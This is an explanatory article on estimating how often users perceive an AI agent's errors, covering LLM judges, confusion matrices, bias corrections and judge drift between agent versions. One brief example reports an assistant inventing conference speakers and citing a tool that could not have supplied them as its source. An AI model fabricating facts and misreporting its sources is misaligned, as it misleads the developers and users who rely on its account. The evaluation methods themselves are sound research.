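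Much of this is dissatisfaction without a perceived error. Someone who gives a thumbs-down to a long answer may have found what she needed in the second paragraph and never thought the answer needed correcting. If she writes "Shorter, please", her complaint counts as a perceived error, as it did for the draft agenda. Misunderstood intent and unfinished work are more likely to be perceived errors, since the user didn't get what she asked for. *WildFeedback* (2024) has separate labels for a style the user dislikes, too little detail, and a request the user feels the assistant ignored.

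The 6.8% doesn't show that factual errors are rare, because every case began with a user who was unhappy enough to say so, and a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain about it. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, though genuine answers satisfied them most.

### What silence hides

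Users can also notice an error and say nothing about it. In *UXBench Pro*, 11.5% of the cases contain a verbal complaint and 39.7% contain an attempt by the user to get a better result, so at least 48.8% contain neither. The users in this last group had all given negative feedback, but a reviewer who had only the text of the conversation would have missed many of them.

An earlier study of voice assistants came closer to observing what users did. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, placed Alexa speakers in 15 older adults' homes for four weeks. They added a recorder that ran during each exchange and for ten seconds afterwards. Of 2,552 queries, 632 (24.76%) had errors. Some were errors that usage logs typically omit, such as requests the speaker didn't detect and attempts to wake it with the wrong name.

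The participants showed they had noticed 79.84% of the breakdowns, either by reacting aloud or by trying to repair them. But only 13.77% of errors drew a spoken or vocal reaction other than an attempt at repair. Most often, people just repeated themselves. A few responded to an error with "thank you" or a kind remark, so politeness doesn't prove that the assistant succeeded. These assistants were much less capable than current agents, and their failures were often obvious, as when the device didn't answer at all. An error such as scheduling a meeting in the wrong time zone is much harder for the user to notice.

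Silence can also mean that the user didn't check. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% when they shared the coding with the agent. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher rate may reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny from developers.

### From 4,000 judged sessions to all 10,000

Suppose only 4,000 of the booking agent's 10,000 sessions contain a user reply that a reviewer can judge. In the other 6,000, the employee either wrote nothing after the agent's first answer or left a message that fits both readings. LangChain's detector skips threads with only one exchange, so it would leave many of these sessions without a verdict. Reviewers find a perceived error in 800 (20%) of the 4,000 judged sessions.

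The rate over all sessions depends on the 6,000 users whose opinion is unknown, called the silent users here for short. If none of them perceived an error, the total is still 800, or 8% of 10,000. If all of them did, the total is 6,800, or 68%. In general, if *s* is the share of silent users who perceived an error:

overall rate = 8% + 0.6 × *s*

The overall rate is 20% only if silent users perceived errors as often as those who replied. A correct booking often needs no reply, so silent users may have perceived fewer errors. But the rate among them could also be higher, because *From Retrieval to Synthesis* lists openly frustrated messages among the strongest signs that a person would soon stop using ChatGPT, and some annoyed users presumably leave without writing one. A team willing to assume that silent users perceived errors no more often than those who replied can narrow the range to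 8–20%, but it should state that assumption next to the figure.

Baumann and colleagues make a similar calculation for sessions their collection may have missed. The sessions they captured had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would fall to 51.2.

A short survey can replace the assumption with evidence. The team could pick 300 silent users at random and ask them, soon after the session, "Did the assistant get anything wrong, or produce something you needed to correct?" The answers are only as good as the response rate, as two hypothetical outcomes show:

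| Users who answer, out of 300 | Users who report an error | Possible values of *s* | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12 | 4% to 64% | 10.4% to 46.4% |
| 270 | 27 | 9% to 19% | 13.4% to 19.4% |

In both cases, 10% of those who answered reported an error, which would suggest an overall rate of 14%. The ranges allow for the possibility that none or all of the people who ignored the survey had seen an error, but they leave out the sampling uncertainty from surveying 300 people instead of 6,000. Reminders and a phone call to those who don't answer therefore help more than sending the survey to thousands of extra people. A single yes-or-no question in the chat window, shown in a random tenth of sessions, might also get more answers than an email.

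Calendar records can raise the minimum. Suppose 500 of the silent employees deleted the agent's event within an hour and created a nearly identical one with a different time or guest. If all of them were correcting the agent, at least 1,300 sessions contain a perceived error, and the minimum rises from 8% to 13%. The maximum stays at 68%, because an employee who left the event alone may still have thought it was wrong. The team should count the replaced events separately, because the specimen rule bases its labels on messages. It should also check a sample with the employees involved, since some will only have changed their plans.

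Surveying a few hundred of the employees who did reply would also be useful. Their answers would show how often a reviewer's label for perceived error, rather than satisfaction, matches what the user says she thought.

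## Building a judge and checking it

At three minutes each, one reviewer would need 500 hours to read all 10,000 booking sessions, so the team needs a judge to do most of the reading. The only detailed public account of building a judge for perceived error is LangChain's June article with Fireworks. The judge did well in the company's tests, but the test sets were small and models generated most of the labels.

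### LangChain's build, step by step

LangChain took conversations from two of its products. Chat-langchain answers questions about the company's software, and Fleet lets people build agents without programming, for jobs such as research and writing documents. The company used only conversations with several turns and held some back for testing.

| Dataset | Conversations | For training | Held out | Labelled as perceived errors |
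|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat-langchain | 885 | 707 | 178 | 24% |
| Fleet | 911 | 727 | 184 | 18% |

It then removed the tool calls and kept every message at full length. Without the tool calls, a judge can't detect some objective errors. In an example from Sentry's *AI agent tradeoffs* (2026), a conference assistant listed Sam Altman among the speakers. When its developer asked for the source, the assistant cited a function that returns only the names and descriptions of conference tracks. Only the tool call shows that the assistant had invented the speakers. Leaving it out matters little for judging perceived error here, because an ordinary user couldn't have opened it either.

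To label the conversations, LangChain first had a panel of models judge each one and accepted their answer if they all agreed. If they disagreed, a second panel read the first panel's verdicts and reasons and decided which verdict was right. People labelled only the conversations on which the second panel also disagreed.

LangChain chose Qwen-3.5-35B, an open model with about 35 billion parameters, as the judge because much smaller models had made too many errors in early trials. After small improvements to the prompt, LangChain *fine-tuned* the model, meaning it continued the model's training on labelled examples, using the 707 chat-langchain conversations. At the overall rate, about 170 of these would contain a perceived error. LangChain also trained a second version on Fleet's 727 conversations instead.

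Both versions used *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many. Training changes only those entries, so it uses far fewer computing resources. This also limits how much training can change the model, which is acceptable if the untuned model can already do most of the task.

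### The scores, counted in conversations

LangChain reports accuracy, the share of held-out conversations where a judge's verdict matched the label. The counts in brackets are accuracy multiplied by the number of conversations.

| Judge | chat-langchain (178) | Fleet (184) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untuned | 90.5% (161) | 83.2% (153) |
| Qwen, tuned on chat-langchain | 96.1% (171) | 90.8% (167) |
| Qwen, tuned on Fleet | 92.7% (165) | 91.3% (168) |
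| Claude Opus | 91.6% (163) | 90.2% (166) |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% (176) | 89.1% (164) |

(One figure doesn't quite fit: 161 of 178 is 90.4%, not 90.5%. All five chat-langchain percentages would fit a total of 179, so one of the published counts may be off by one.)

The article concludes that the tuned judge outperforms Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, as well as GPT-5.5. On Fleet, which the chat-langchain version was not trained on, the tuned judge got one more conversation right than Opus and three more than GPT-5.5. On chat-langchain, it got five fewer right than GPT-5.5. Over both datasets, GPT-5.5 got 340 of 362 conversations right, the tuned judge 338 and Opus 329.

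Differences this small could easily be due to chance. On 184 conversations, a score near 91% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual formula gives margins that are too narrow on small test sets. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 85.7% to 94.2% for the tuned judge's 167 out of 184. The Fleet scores of Opus and GPT-5.5 are both well inside that range.

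Every judge labelled the same conversations, so a more sensitive test compares two judges only where their verdicts differed. LangChain doesn't publish those cases, but the totals are enough to show that neither judge's lead is conclusive. On Fleet, the tuned judge's lead would be most convincing if it got three conversations right that GPT-5.5 got wrong, and none the other way round. Two equally good judges would still split three such conversations 3–0, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. On chat-langchain, GPT-5.5 led by five, and even a 5–0 split would happen by chance one time in 16.

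The evidence that fine-tuning helped is stronger. The chat-langchain version got 14 more Fleet conversations right than the untuned model. That difference is unlikely to be luck if the two share at least a handful of errors. The chat-langchain version also came within one conversation of the version trained on Fleet. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, since the Fleet version got six fewer chat-langchain conversations right than the version trained on that dataset. Both datasets come from people using one software company's products, so employees booking meetings may complain in ways that neither dataset includes.

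### What accuracy hides

Most threads contain no perceived error, so a judge can have high accuracy without finding any. If the held-out Fleet conversations have the dataset's overall base rate of 18%, about 33 of the 184 contain a perceived error. A judge that always answered "false" would then get the other 151 right (82%), only two fewer than the 153 the untuned Qwen got right.

IBM's *What is Model Evaluation?* illustrates the same problem with a cancer detector that classifies every scan as negative. The problem can also arise with language model judges. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several judges with human ratings on seven public benchmarks. On one of them, a rule that always gave the same answer was right 60.0% of the time, while the three language models they tested scored between 39.2% and 54.6%.

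An accuracy close to 82% doesn't prove that the untuned Qwen was useless, however. It gave 31 wrong verdicts on Fleet. It found only two of the 33 perceived errors if those verdicts were all misses, but all 33 if they were all false alarms. The tuned judge gave 17 wrong verdicts, so it found between 16 and 33. LangChain's article gives only accuracy, so readers can't tell how many perceived errors either judge found.

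Separating the two kinds of mistake requires a *confusion matrix*, a table of the judge's verdicts against the labels. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers label 500 of the booking agent's threads, and a judge then reads the same ones:

| | Reviewers found a perceived error (100) | Reviewers found none (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the thread (120) | 80 | 40 |
| Judge does not flag it (380) | 20 | 360 |

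The judge's accuracy is 440 out of 500, or 88%. Three other measures each use one row or column of the table:

- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of perceived errors that the judge flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of other threads that the judge leaves unflagged: 360 of 400, or 90%.

One in three flags is therefore wrong, even though the judge is 88% accurate. The judge also flags 24% of threads, while reviewers found perceived errors in 20%. The team can correct for this bias if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

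Precision depends on the base rate even when the judge stays the same. If only 5% of threads contained a perceived error, 1,000 threads would include 50 of them. The judge would find 40 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950, so its precision would fall to about 30%. Precision measured on one agent is therefore a poor guide to precision on another agent with fewer perceived errors.

*Cohen's kappa*, used earlier to compare annotators, puts the whole table into one number by removing the agreement expected from chance:

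kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the judge flags 24% of threads and the reviewers label 20% true. If their labels were independent, both would be "true" in 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of threads and "false" in 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%, so chance agreement is 65.6%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. A judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 80% but a kappa of zero.

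A judge with lower accuracy can have a higher kappa if chance agreement is also lower. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI models, a judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, slightly less than in the booking example, but its kappa was higher, at 0.71. These figures imply a chance agreement of only about 54%, so the two answers must have been close to equally common.

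### Whose opinion the labels record

All these measures assume the labels are correct. In LangChain's build, people saw only the conversations that had divided two panels, so most labels are presumably models' guesses at what users thought. A judge could match those labels and still be wrong about what users thought.

Suppose an employee answers an 8 am booking with "Lovely, another early one." If every model on the panel misclassifies this as thanks, the label is "false". A judge trained on such labels will probably answer "false" too, and the test will count that as right and the correct answer, "true", as wrong. LangChain also doesn't name the models on its panels. If GPT-5.5 was one of them, its score of 176 out of 178 partly measures agreement with its own labels.

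If the panel's labels misrepresent the user in 10% of conversations, a judge that disagrees with 9% of the labels could disagree with users in anywhere from 1% to 19% of conversations. The rate would be 1% if every disagreement corrected one of the panel's mistakes, and 19% if the judge repeated all of those mistakes and added its own.

Unanimous panels would be reassuring if each model made its own separate mistakes, but models tend to make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on a task where judges pick the better of two responses. They converted a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the average correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors:

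effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The errors of ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of about 0.21, so together they provided as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges. Three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. If two such judges each have an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

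Choosing panel members from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did. Adding smaller open models provided more independent evidence, but on one of the two benchmarks the majority vote of the three strongest models was still more accurate.

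Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern on a benchmark of whole dialogues, a task closer to reading threads. Judges agreed with one another much more (0.61 on a version of kappa for ordered ratings) than with the human ratings (0.35). The human raters agreed with each other even less (0.29), so noisy ratings may explain part of the gap. But the judges also made the same mistakes. Across the benchmarks, when a fast classifier called Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

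Some evidence supports LangChain's method. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two models and a group of paid annotators guessed which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying. The models agreed with each other on 74% of pairs. On those pairs, excluding ties, they matched the annotators 83.2% of the time. The annotators matched one another only 47.4% of the time when ties were included, so a label that two models agree on may well be more consistent than one person's opinion.

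Still, those annotators were outsiders guessing at a user's view, just as the models were. The same limit applies to *GAUGE* (2026), in which three annotators independently rated satisfaction in 150 transcripts. Two models' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 and 0.85, close to the 0.85 between the annotators themselves. The benchmark's users were simulated, so no real user could say whether the annotators were right.

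### Checking the judge against users

The most direct check is to ask users whether they thought the agent had made a mistake and compare their answers with the judge's verdicts. This check matters because language models can be poor at predicting users' ratings. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people about a research assistant that tailored its reports to them. Participants were satisfied with 73% of its outputs, and no language model tested predicted their ratings better than always guessing the most common one. A judge of perceived error is also given the user's reply, so it should do better, but measuring how much better requires a comparison with users.

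The next best labels come from people who haven't seen any model's verdict. These may not be closer to the user's view than a model's labels are. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared people's own labels for the emotions in their posts with labels from human annotators and language models. Agreement was low for both, with kappas between 0 and 0.45, and the models did better than the humans on most emotions. But hand labels are independent of the models under test, so they can expose a mistake that every model on a panel makes.

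Hand labelling is affordable for most teams. Two reviewers who each label 500 threads, at three minutes a thread, need 50 hours in total. Annotators for *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* earned $12 an hour, and 50 hours at that rate would cost $600. However, the booking threads contain colleagues' names and calendars, so the team would probably use its own staff and pay several times as much. A team that already has labels from a panel of models could start by hand-labelling 200 of the threads on which the panel was unanimous. This takes the two reviewers 20 hours and shows how often the unanimous labels were wrong.

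Asking users costs less per answer but needs their cooperation. If users perceive errors in 20% of outputs, the team needs 500 answers to find 100 perceived errors, which means 1,000 requests if half the employees reply. Interviews give richer answers but take far longer. Balepur and colleagues' interviews lasted 90 minutes each, or more than 31 hours in total. Users may also be too lenient. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people were much more lenient when explicitly rating a model than in their interview answers, so asking specifically about mistakes is safer than asking for a score.

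A sensible compromise is to hand-label 500 threads and ask the employees behind 100 of them whether they thought the agent's output was wrong. The hand labels test the judge, and the employees' answers show how far to trust the hand labels.

### The August release

LangChain has not published a check of this kind for the detector it sells. In August, Broekhuizen and colleagues announced that the detector had outperformed every frontier model in the company's own benchmark while cutting the cost of evaluation by 82%. They did not report the scores, the names of the models, or the size of the benchmark.

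The cost claims are also hard to compare with those in June. An 82% saving makes the detector about 5.6 times cheaper than the alternative, while the June article claimed a factor of 10 to 100. According to the announcement, savings depend on the threads and reached 98%, or a factor of 50, for some early customers. LangChain may have compared different things, such as its own computing costs in June and customers' bills in August.

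In the announcement, an engineer at Vanta, an early customer, praises the detector's convenience, calling it a safety net that was ready from the first day, but this isn't evidence that it is accurate. Nobody outside LangChain appears to have published a test of the detector, and LangChain still labels the product a beta.

A customer can run its own test by comparing the detector's verdicts with hand labels, but LangChain's software offers little help with this. *Introducing Align Evals* (LangChain, 2025) presented a tool for bringing a judge closer to human preferences, but the tool stopped supporting judges of whole threads in September, according to the *LangSmith Cloud changelog* (LangChain, 2026). The customer needs to repeat the test from time to time because LangChain can change the model and the prompt.

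### A procedure for a team's own judge

The booking team can use the same labelled threads to test LangChain's detector or to build its own judge. It should draw them at random from all threads with a user reply. If the team read only flagged threads, it could measure the judge's precision but wouldn't find the errors the judge missed.

A thousand threads is a reasonable target, with half used to develop the judge and half to test it. At a base rate of 20%, each half contains about 100 perceived errors. If the judge finds 80 of the 100 in the test half, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 71% to 87%. With only 33 perceived errors, as in LangChain's Fleet test, finding 27 would give a wider interval of 66% to 91%.

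Two reviewers then label every thread using the written rule. *Tiny Moves* (2026) is a good model for this step, because its raters saw neither each other's labels nor the judge's. The reviewers' agreement with each other shows how well a judge can reasonably be expected to do. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a judge's kappa with human labels was only 0.41 to 0.47, but two people labelling the same items reached only 0.40. That comparison used 30 items, so it is worth labelling the whole sample twice.

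Two labels on one thread still count as one observation, and counting them separately can give misleading results. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every judge's vote separately found a significant difference where a test that counted each item once did not.

When reviewers disagree, a third person can decide, or the team can ask the employee. *Tiny Moves* counts an error only if both raters flag it. For perceived error, that rule would lower the base rate and make a judge seem to flag too much. The team should keep the original labels so that it can calculate the reviewers' agreement. It should also report how many threads ended as "cannot tell" and how the judge treated them, because deleting the hard threads would make the test easier than real use.

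The team should split the sample by employee, keeping each person's threads in the same half. If someone always complains with "nope, other Dana" and her threads fall in both halves, the judge can learn the phrase in one half and score higher by recognising it in the other. LangChain doesn't describe how it divided its conversations. Heavy users are a second problem because their threads resemble one another, so they give less information than the same number of threads from different people. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for such clusters gave misleading margins of error on small samples. A limit of, say, three threads per employee avoids most of this problem.

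It makes sense to start with a prompted judge. Opus and GPT-5.5 did well in LangChain's tests without fine-tuning, and a team can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. Adding labelled examples to the prompt may help further. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), human annotations made models agree more with carefully made labels and with each other. But those annotations were about the same cases the models were judging, so examples from other threads may help less.

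Fine-tuning is worth considering when a large model is too expensive to run on every thread. It needs a third set of labelled threads. LangChain used about 700, while Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* describes training on 5,400 pairs of responses and claims a 15-fold saving on a service the company sells. A tuned judge may also be less reliable on unfamiliar complaints. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models better at detecting the types of conversational error they had trained on but barely helped with new ones. If the booking agent gains a new feature, such as reserving rooms, the team should label some of those threads before trusting the judge on them.

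A cheaper alternative is a *decision model*, such as Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. LangChain now lets customers use decision models on whole threads. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main comparison, language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev but were significantly more accurate in only four of 27 comparisons. The tests covered essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies but not perceived error, so the team would still have to try a decision model on its own threads.

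If the judge returns a probability, the team has to choose the *threshold* above which it flags a thread. Here are hypothetical results on the 500 development threads, of which 100 contain a perceived error:

| Threshold | Perceived errors found | Wrong flags | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 92 | 92% | 77% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 80% | 90% | 67% |
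| 0.8 | 55 | 8 | 55% | 98% | 87% |

If people will read every flagged thread and have little time, 0.8 wastes the least of it. If missing a complaint is a serious problem, 0.3 is better, although half the flags will be wrong.

The team could also accept the judge's confident verdicts and pass the uncertain ones to a larger model or a human reviewer. Using a larger model only for uncertain verdicts costs less than using it for all of them, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that this gained at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds, because the models were mostly wrong on the same cases. A human reviewer is more likely to catch those shared mistakes.

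After fixing the prompt, model and threshold, the team runs the judge on the test half and reports the confusion matrix. If the team changes the judge in response to the result, it needs new threads for the next test, because the changes may work only on the threads already used.

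## Turning verdicts into a rate and comparing versions

Suppose the booking team's finished judge flags 80 of the 100 perceived errors in the test half and wrongly flags 28 of the other 400 threads. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 93%. Of the 4,000 threads with a user reply that a reviewer could judge, 3,000 have no hand label. The judge flags 600 of these, or 20%. That figure isn't the rate of perceived error, because it includes wrong flags and leaves out perceived errors that the judge missed, and these mistakes would cancel out only by coincidence.

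### Correcting the flagged share

The flagged share has two parts: the perceived errors that the judge finds, and the other threads that it flags by mistake. If *r* is the true rate of perceived error:

flagged share = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

Grouping the terms that contain *r* gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *r*

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

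*r* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the booking agent, this is (0.20 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.73, or 17.8%. That is about 534 threads with a perceived error. The judge flagged 427 of them, missed 107, and wrongly flagged 173 other threads.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge answers. They also show that the bias changes direction with the true rate. For the booking judge, the flagged share is too high when the true rate is below 25.9% and too low when it is above:

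| True rate | Flagged share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 10.7% |
| 17.8% | 20.0% |
| 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 40% | 36.2% |

Even if no user ever perceived an error, the judge would flag 7% of threads. The flagged share also understates improvements. If the true rate fell from 17.8% to 5%, a drop of almost 13 points, the flagged share would drop by only about 9 points.

Statisticians call the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, *Youden's index*. It is how often the judge flags threads with a perceived error (80%) minus how often it flags other threads (7%). If the index were zero, the judge would flag both equally often, and the flagged share would contain no information about the rate. The closer the index is to zero, the more the formula magnifies errors in its inputs.

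The corrected rate still covers only threads with a reply, so the uncertainty about silent users remains.

### The margin of error

The team estimated sensitivity and specificity from only 500 threads, and the margin of error should reflect that. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report judges' scores with neither a correction nor a confidence interval. Lee and colleagues give a standard approximation for the variance of the corrected rate:

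variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

*p* is the flagged share of the *n* = 3,000 unlabelled threads, *Sp* and *Se* are the specificity and sensitivity, and *J* is Youden's index. The labelled sample contains *m*₀ = 400 threads without a perceived error and *m*₁ = 100 with one. The three terms in the brackets are 0.000053, 0.000110 and 0.000051. Dividing their sum by 0.73² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.0 points, so the 95% margin is ±3.9 points. With the paper's adjustment for small samples, the interval is 13.9% to 21.9%.

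A margin based on the 3,000 verdicts alone would be 1.4 points, which is far too narrow. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the labelled threads, so even running the judge on a million more threads would shrink the full margin only to 3.4 points.

### Combining hand labels with the judge's verdicts

The 500 labelled threads are a random sample, so the 20% rate that reviewers found in them is already an estimate, with a margin of 3.5 points. The corrected rate has a slightly wider margin of 3.9 points, even though it also uses 3,000 verdicts.

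*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same data. It starts with the judge's flagged share in the large sample and subtracts the amount by which the judge overcounted in the small one:

rate = flagged share of unlabelled threads − (flagged share of labelled threads − hand-labelled rate)

In the test half, the judge flagged 108 of 500 threads (21.6%), while reviewers found perceived errors in 100 (20%). The judge therefore overcounted by 1.6 points. Subtracting that difference from the 20% flagged in the large sample gives 18.4%.

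A tuned version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

rate = hand-labelled rate + *λ* × (flagged share of unlabelled threads − flagged share of labelled threads)

If *λ* is 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge's verdicts, and if *λ* is 1, it is the same as in the first formula. The best value of *λ* depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels and on the sizes of the two samples. Here it is about 0.59.

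| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 20.0% | 1.4 (ignores the judge's errors) |
| Hand labels only | 20.0% | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 17.8% | 3.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 18.4% | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 19.1% | 2.6 |

Without a judge, reviewers would have to label about 880 threads to get a margin of 2.6 points. In the first month, the team could match that without the judge, because it also labels the development half by hand, and all 1,000 labels together give a margin of 2.5 points. The judge saves more work in later months. With 200 new labels, the margin would be 5.5 points without the judge and about 4.0 with the judge's verdicts on the other 3,800 threads.

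Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older Rogan–Gladen correction when samples are large. It also did better in their simulations with smaller samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it can stay accurate when the labelled items differ from those the judge reads.

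For example, suppose the team reuses its labels in a later month, when the true rate has fallen from 20% to 10% but the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The judge flags 14.3% of threads. The Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives 10%, while subtracting the old overcount of 1.6 points gives 12.7%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore suits a team that has to rely on old labels, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that assumption if reviewers label a random sample of the current threads. The booking team can label such a sample, so the tuned version is the better choice for its monthly rate.

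### When a new version changes the judge's accuracy

A new version of the agent can easily change the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the old booking agent answered a correction with "Sorry, I booked the wrong day", and the new one writes "Of course! It's now on the 13th." The employee's opinion is the same in both cases, but the judge no longer has the apology to go on, and its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. If the true rate is still 17.8% and the specificity is still 93%, the flagged share will be:

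0.60 × 0.178 + 0.07 × 0.822 = 16.4%

Users perceive just as many errors as before, even though the flagged share has fallen from 20% to 16.4%. Judging more threads won't correct this misleading result. With 3,000 threads from each version, a standard test would find the fall statistically significant, because the judge does flag fewer threads.

Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates makes the comparison worse:

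| How the team calculates the rate | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Flagged share | 20.0% | 16.4% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 17.8% | 12.9% |
| Corrected with error rates averaged over both versions | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 17.8% | 17.8% |

The false improvement grows from 3.6 to 4.9 points because the correction divides it by Youden's index, 0.73. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* identifies the same problem when researchers use one shared set of labels to correct the scores of several models. In the booking example, the correction gives the right answer only when each version has its own labels.

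### How much judges' errors vary between agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this effect for judges of task success, which is closer to objective error than to perceived error. The main test used 35 coding agents with the same simple framework but different models and settings. All had tried to fix the same 250 software issues, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. Three language models read each issue and proposed fix, without the test results, and judged whether the fix had worked. Li also chose 20 pairs of related versions in advance, most of them successive releases, to check whether the judges' verdicts and the test results favored the same version.

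The judges' error rates varied widely. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed fixes, depending on which agent had written them. The variation was smaller on expert-labelled web tasks, where a GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed attempts. Some of this variation is because agents fail at different tasks. But when Li compared failed fixes for the same issue, all three judges were more likely to accept those from more successful agents.

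This affected decisions about which version was better. In eight of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs of versions, each scored by three judges), the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests couldn't confirm. For one pair, the success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points, while two judges' verdicts showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates was worse than no correction in 59 of the 60 comparisons, and it raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' median Youden indices on these pairs were 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction typically multiplied errors by about three to five. It would magnify errors much less with a judge as accurate as the booking team's.

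In a separate test on customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, ranked two agents in the wrong order. On retail tasks, GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the final state of the database, but the judge scored it 17.8 points better. Claude often called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's policy forbids. The database check doesn't test for this, but the judge cited it in nearly a third of the successful Claude conversations it rejected. Its scores therefore partly measured compliance with that rule. A judge of perceived error would have a similar problem if it also flagged contradictions that users hadn't noticed.

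Li's code and individual verdicts are private, so other researchers can't yet check the analysis. The projects' tests are also sometimes wrong, and no one has yet reviewed the fixes by hand. The sizes of these effects are therefore uncertain, but the booking example shows that even a modest change in sensitivity can produce a false improvement.

### A judge that passes almost everything

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares a judge with human reviewers on conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Im ran 2,160 conversations and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each one from its transcript, including tool calls. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Im weighted the results to represent the full set.

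| Did the agent handle the task correctly? | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| The judge and the reviewers agreed | 58.4% |
| The judge passed it, the reviewers failed it | 39.9% |
| The judge failed it, the reviewers passed it | 1.8% |

The reviewers failed about 43% of conversations. The judge failed only about 8% of those, and about 3% of the ones the reviewers passed. As a detector of failures, it therefore had a sensitivity of about 8%, a specificity of about 97% and a Youden index of roughly 0.04. A Rogan–Gladen correction would be useless here because it would magnify any error in the numbers more than 20 times.

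However, when the judge evaluated the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so judging a conversation again is a poor test of whether the first verdict was right.

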